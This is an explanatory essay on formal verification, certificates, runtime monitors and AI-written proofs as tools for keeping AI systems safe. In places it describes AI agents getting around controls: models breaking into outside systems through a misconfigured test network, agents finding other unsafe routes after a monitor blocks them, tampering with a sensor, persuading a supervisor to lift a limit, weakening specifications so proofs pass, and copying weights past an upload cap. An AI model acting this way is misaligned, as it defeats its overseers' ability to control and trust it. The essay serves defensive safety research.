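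Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, went far beyond this, finding neural certificates for a road traffic model with 1,000 variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. Competing methods either failed to find a certificate or ran out of memory. Their own method needed no equations for these systems, only a simulator that could run from any starting state.

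The method works for monotone systems, in which a larger state or input now never leads to a smaller state later. Traffic can be monotone, since adding cars to the roads now doesn't lead to fewer cars a minute later. If "unsafe" means too many cars, a verifier can divide the possible states into boxes and check only the fullest corner of each, because every other state in the box is at least as safe. Under mild assumptions about the boxes, the number of simulator runs grows linearly with the number of variables instead of exponentially.

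Alavi and colleagues also cover "robust safety", which requires the system to stay safe for every possible sequence of inputs. If the inputs are, for example, an AI's decisions about traffic lights, such a certificate holds for any AI, as long as the system is monotone in those decisions too. Many systems aren't monotone. For example, a full warehouse today can lead to smaller orders and an emptier warehouse next month. Any system can be represented inside a larger monotone one, as they note, but this can make the bounds looser.

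A trained certificate does not prove safety until someone has checked it at every state. Training usually penalises violations at sampled states, and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) notes that the result is "not necessarily a valid certificate". *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the penalty over whole sets of states, so a penalty of zero proves the certificate valid. The paper reports that this method scales well as the number of variables grows.

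None of these systems resembles an office, a laboratory or the internet. Engineers understand how a road network behaves and can describe one with thousands of variables, but nobody has a list of the variables needed to describe the surroundings of a general-purpose AI.

### When the environment doesn't fit the model

All these guarantees replace assumptions about the AI with assumptions about its environment. If a storm can add 3 to the tank's level in a minute, opening the valve at level 8 may cause an overflow, but the shield will still allow it. The shield's proof remains valid because Alshiekh and colleagues define the safety game so that the system wins automatically if the environment does something the model rules out. The designer could allow for storms by also forbidding the valve to open at level 8, but only if they anticipated storms.

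The model must also include the sensors. If the gauge can be wrong by 1, the true level may be 9 when the gauge reads 8, so the shield must forbid opening at any reading of 8 or above. An AI that could tamper with the gauge would defeat the shield without choosing a forbidden action.

Guaranteed Safe AI also depends on a world model, and monitoring is again a partial remedy. Giacobbe and colleagues show how to monitor a probabilistic certificate, which isn't simple because V can rise by chance on any step even when the certificate is valid. Their monitor places imaginary bets that V will rise by more than it should. Suppose an alarm goes off if a stake of 1 grows to 20. If the certificate is valid, the bets make no profit on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%.

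One of their examples is a robot whose certificate assumes that it slips backwards on a quarter of its steps. The monitor can multiply its money by 1.75 after each slip and by 0.75 after each successful step, which on average leaves the total unchanged if the assumption holds. If the robot comes to a slope and starts slipping on 60% of its steps, the money typically reaches 20 after about 14 steps.

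The 5% limit applies to false alarms, not to missed problems. How quickly a monitor detects a real problem depends on the problem's size and the betting strategy, and Giacobbe and colleagues could assess this speed only by experiment. If a certificate is wrong only about a single rare disaster, the monitor might have nothing to detect until the disaster happens.

### Effects that bypass the check

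In these proofs, "every action" means every action on a list. In *Containment Verification* (2026), Moon and Varshney machine-checked a small framework for running AI agents, and their proof covers every action that a model might emit. They state that the result assumes every outside effect goes through the checked interface. Bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the software that runs the framework could let an agent act outside that interface, which the proof doesn't cover.

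This assumption can fail for mundane reasons. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

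The assumption is harder to rely on with a more capable AI, because the AI may look for ways around a refusal. Dantas and colleagues report that monitoring agents as they run is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on them, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study they reviewed of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in twenty correctly and without breaking a rule, because they tried other unsafe ways of doing the work. This is a single study, and its monitor wasn't a shield computed from a game, but it suggests that a list of forbidden actions drawn up one at a time will have gaps, and that an agent trained to finish its task will tend to find them.

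### Harm through text

A proof can cover every message an agent could send without covering how those messages affect the people who read them. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee. The checking software can limit who receives a message, how long it is and how many messages the agent sends in an hour. It can't distinguish a fair summary from a lie, because nobody knows how to write a reliable test for honesty.

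An agent can also use text to get around limits on its other actions. If the purchasing agent persuades its supervisor to raise the spending limit to £50,000, the payment software will correctly enforce the new limit. To rule this out, the environment model would have to include how the supervisor responds to arguments. A cautious model would allow that some message could persuade the supervisor of anything, and a shield computed from that model would block every message.

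A company can avoid much of the problem by not letting the AI write free text. An AI purchasing agent could fill in order forms with a supplier, a product, a quantity and a price, and a program could check each entry. An AI that gives medical advice or writes policy papers can't work this way, because the text is what people want from it.

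## What changes when AI writes the proofs?

A spending limit that holds for every possible agent still depends on ordinary software. Somebody has to show that the payment program, the logging program and the operating system beneath them have no bug that lets a forbidden order through. Until recently this took so much expert work that few projects attempted it. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4's proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to verify 8,700 lines of C code, or about two lines of code per working day.

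In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change these economics. He called proof writing one of the best uses for language models because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense. The proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large test of this idea from October 2026. In a collaboration between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

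The researchers didn't have to invent the specifications. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. To fuzz a library, somebody writes a short test program that feeds arbitrary bytes to it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers converted these existing tests into formal specifications automatically. In simplified form, each one is

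for every input x smaller than 64 MB: run(M, p, x) ends in a normal exit

where p is the compiled test program, including the library code it uses, and M is a mathematical model of the computer. A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error (such as writing past the end of a block of memory) and no failed assertion, which is a check that programmers put into their own code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the number of test programs as 239. A fuzzer might try a hundred million inputs. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, and each proof covers all of them.

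The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, a proof language, 900 times as many as seL4's. According to OpenNET, a program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines. That is about 33 lines per instruction, compared with 23 per line of C for seL4. But the seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, while a library could satisfy Claude's theorem and still return the wrong answer every time, as long as it didn't crash or fail one of the assertions.

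Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Separately, it proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's public standard, which is a much stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash.

The model M describes a RISC-V processor running Linux. Because the proof is about compiled code, a compiler bug can't invalidate it. But most servers and laptops use other processors, so they don't run the machine code Claude verified. Many of them use x86 processors, whose instruction set is harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a first step for x86, a machine-checked proof about one complete Linux program. The project combined frontier models with expert human guidance.

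Other projects report similar savings. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with a fleet of AI agents and consumer subscriptions took five weeks to build a stack that runs from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Some layers are verified more thoroughly than others. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. At the pace of the seL4 project, that would have taken 1,300 person-years, though AI-written proofs may well be wordier than an expert's.

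Old code for critical infrastructure is harder to verify because it runs to millions of lines and wasn't written with proofs in mind. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project that aims to cut the time for this work from person-years to person-days, but the project has yet to demonstrate this at scale.

### A verifier written by an AI agent

Vibecheck, an AI-written tool, came second in the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers, solving only 56 fewer problems than the winner, α,β-CROWN. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists nine people on α,β-CROWN's team and seven earlier pieces of research behind the tool. Vibecheck comes from Stony Brook University, which also entered nnenum, a tool that finished eleventh but ran without a GPU.

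So writing the software no longer seems to be a big obstacle to building a good verifier, but it is harder to know whether to trust the result. When Claude writes a Rocq proof, a separate program checks every step. A tool in the competition only has to answer that a property holds, and that answer stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A bug that made Vibecheck declare an unsafe network safe would therefore go unnoticed unless somebody found a counterexample.

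The remedy is for the AI-written verifier to export a certificate with each answer, as some verifiers for ReLU networks already do.

### What cheaper proofs leave untouched

Of the obstacles to verification, AI most directly removes the labour of writing proofs and keeping them up to date. A proof applies to one version of a program. When experts had to repair the proof after every change, there was little point in verifying software that changed weekly. If an AI can redo the proof overnight, a company can keep a payment system verified and still update it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also suggests tools for proving that an AI's rewrite of a program behaves like the original, so people could accept a faster version without auditing it line by line.

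Having AI write the proofs doesn't remove the limits from complexity theory. The AI is itself an algorithm, so Rice's theorem applies to it. Most experts' beliefs about complexity also imply that some safe models have no short proof of safety, and if that is right, a more intelligent AI won't find one.

These limits rarely matter for ordinary software, because the programmers usually had a reason to think it would work. A programmer who sets aside 100 bytes and then copies at most 100 bytes into them knows why the copy is safe, and the proof spells that reason out. A language model's weights weren't written by anyone, and nobody knows of a comparable reason why the model would never help with a weapon. Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross, two of the researchers on the October study, also led the 2024 work on compact proofs about tiny transformers. Those proofs had to allow for everything an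 explanation left out, and writing more lines of proof doesn't solve that problem. An AI might eventually be good enough at interpretability to supply the missing explanations. The October result isn't evidence that it can, because the libraries in that study already had explanations for why they worked.

Nor do cheap proofs correct a world model that leaves out something important, such as the tax bill in the wages example.

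### Where the trust goes

A mathematician who wants to rely on Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem only needs to read the theorem's one-line statement and the definitions it uses. Few safety properties can be stated that briefly. The company Succinct used Claude to check proofs about a cryptographic protocol. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of careful review. For a full protocol, that can mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean, but this was still much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. The team also had Claude lay out the formal statements next to their English versions, which made them quicker to compare.

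Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description, mostly in Lean, of a toolkit for building agents. The work took a couple of short prompts and led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real. But such a proof is about the AI's description of the code, and the code itself may behave differently. The October study avoids this gap by reasoning about the machine code directly.

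Alperen Keles is enthusiastic about verification but distrusts the label "formally verified". In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) points out that anyone can inspect a bug report, whereas a single mistake in the definitions, the model or the prover can invalidate a whole proof. He grants that verifying compiled code reduces what people have to trust, but they still have to trust models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

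Keles also thinks that easier proofs have weakened an older safeguard. When verifying a system took years, its developers' reputations depended on proving something worthwhile, other experts reviewed the work, and later projects built on it. Some of those systems still had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, far more than experts can review. He wants people to stop using the phrase and say which properties of which system they have proved, and what they are trusting. That seems right, and some already do it. By his account, Anthropic's announcement stated its limitations and its trusted base, and a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs.

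He also argues that correctness gets harder to define the closer software comes to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, because no formula defines a good seat. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent's spending limit is easier to specify than the fairness of its report to the supervisor.

### When AI writes the specification too

Kleppmann's reassurance about AI-written proofs doesn't extend to AI-written specifications, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof of a bad specification. People will be tempted to have AI write specifications too if reviewing them is now the slow part.

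*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which AI-written verified code can fail. The verifier may reject the proof. It may accept a proof that has no connection to the specification. Or the proof may use a specification that doesn't capture what people wanted. The paper offers an automatic test for the second kind of failure in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. To pass, the code must include at least one guarantee about its result that refers to a definition in the specification.

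Here is a purchasing program that passes this test:

```
predicate WithinLimit(total: int) { true }

method Buy(spent: int, order: int) returns (total: int)
  ensures WithinLimit(total)
{
  total := spent + order;
}
```

Dafny proves the promise, which is the line that begins with `ensures`. But the first line defines every total as within the limit, so the program can spend any amount. Replacing `true` with `total <= 10000` would make Dafny reject the program until someone added a check on the order. *Verified but Vacuous* acknowledges that its test can't catch an empty definition like this one.

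A person would spot the problem here in seconds, but real examples are less obvious. An AI agent attacked a file-compression program in April 2026. As kirancodes quotes it, one of the main theorems about that program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under one gigabyte. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, without compressing anything. Other theorems about the same program may rule this out, but someone has to notice that they are needed.

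An AI that writes both the specification and the program can also succeed easily by weakening the specification until the proof goes through. Training that rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted its work would favour this behaviour, even if the AI had no intent to deceive. So the specification should come from a source other than the AI whose work is being checked, and the prover shouldn't be able to change it. The October study handled this well, because people had written the fuzz tests for another purpose before Claude tried to prove anything. The zlib standard is similarly independent, but no comparable tests or standard exist for "never mislead the supervisor".

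A second AI could draft or criticise specifications, and would probably catch many errors, including the ones above. But if the two models were trained similarly, they might misread a request in the same way. People would still have to decide whether the final wording matches what they meant.

### Which designs benefit

AI-written proofs help most with conventional code, and every kind of AI system needs a lot of it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the Keystone project, which has funding from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and aims to provide machine-checked guarantees for the software that runs language models for their users. Many customers' requests share one GPU, and a fault could expose one customer's data to another or bring down the service. Customers must be kept separate whether the model is a transformer or a state space model. Switching from the first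 to the second would mean redoing some proofs, because the software would have to manage a fixed-size state instead of a growing store of context, but AI has made proofs much easier to redo.

Such software might also narrow the gap between a network's mathematical model and the network that runs. Verifiers have trouble with rounding partly because the order in which the hardware will add numbers is unknown. If engineers proved that the serving software always used one specified order, a verifier could use that order in its calculations. Computing useful bounds for the network would still be hard.

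*AI Security Priorities* proposes several components to put around an AI agent. One is network equipment with a proven limit on how much data the agent can upload. An AI with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has 140 GB of weights. Under a limit of 1 GB per day, it would need 140 days to copy them to an outside computer, or 35 days if it first compressed each weight to four bits. The limit works equally well against an AI of any design, provided every connection goes through the verified equipment. Another component is a logging system with a proof that its records are complete and unaltered. Rules about sequences of actions depend on such a log.

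How much AI-written proofs help inside the AI itself depends on how much of its design is explicit code. For a neurosymbolic system, AI can write and verify the rule-checking program. For a planner, it can verify the search and the program that checks the chosen plan, but this doesn't directly help with the learned world model. These methods have almost nothing to work on inside a large language model that does everything in its weights, or inside a recurrent or looped model. Because AI makes proofs easier to produce, developers have a new reason to move work out of the weights and into programs wherever they can specify it.

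Researchers have not settled whether that will go far enough to matter. The *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security research, and they disagreed most about building verifiable and robust AI architectures. The variance of their ratings was 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 for monitoring agents based on language models. They disagreed second most about analysing features and circuits inside networks. Only about a dozen people rated verifiable architectures, and fewer rated the analysis of features and circuits, well over a year before Claude's 123 libraries. The new results should make the explicit parts of a verifiable architecture look more tractable to them, but give the sceptics little reason to change their minds about the learned parts.
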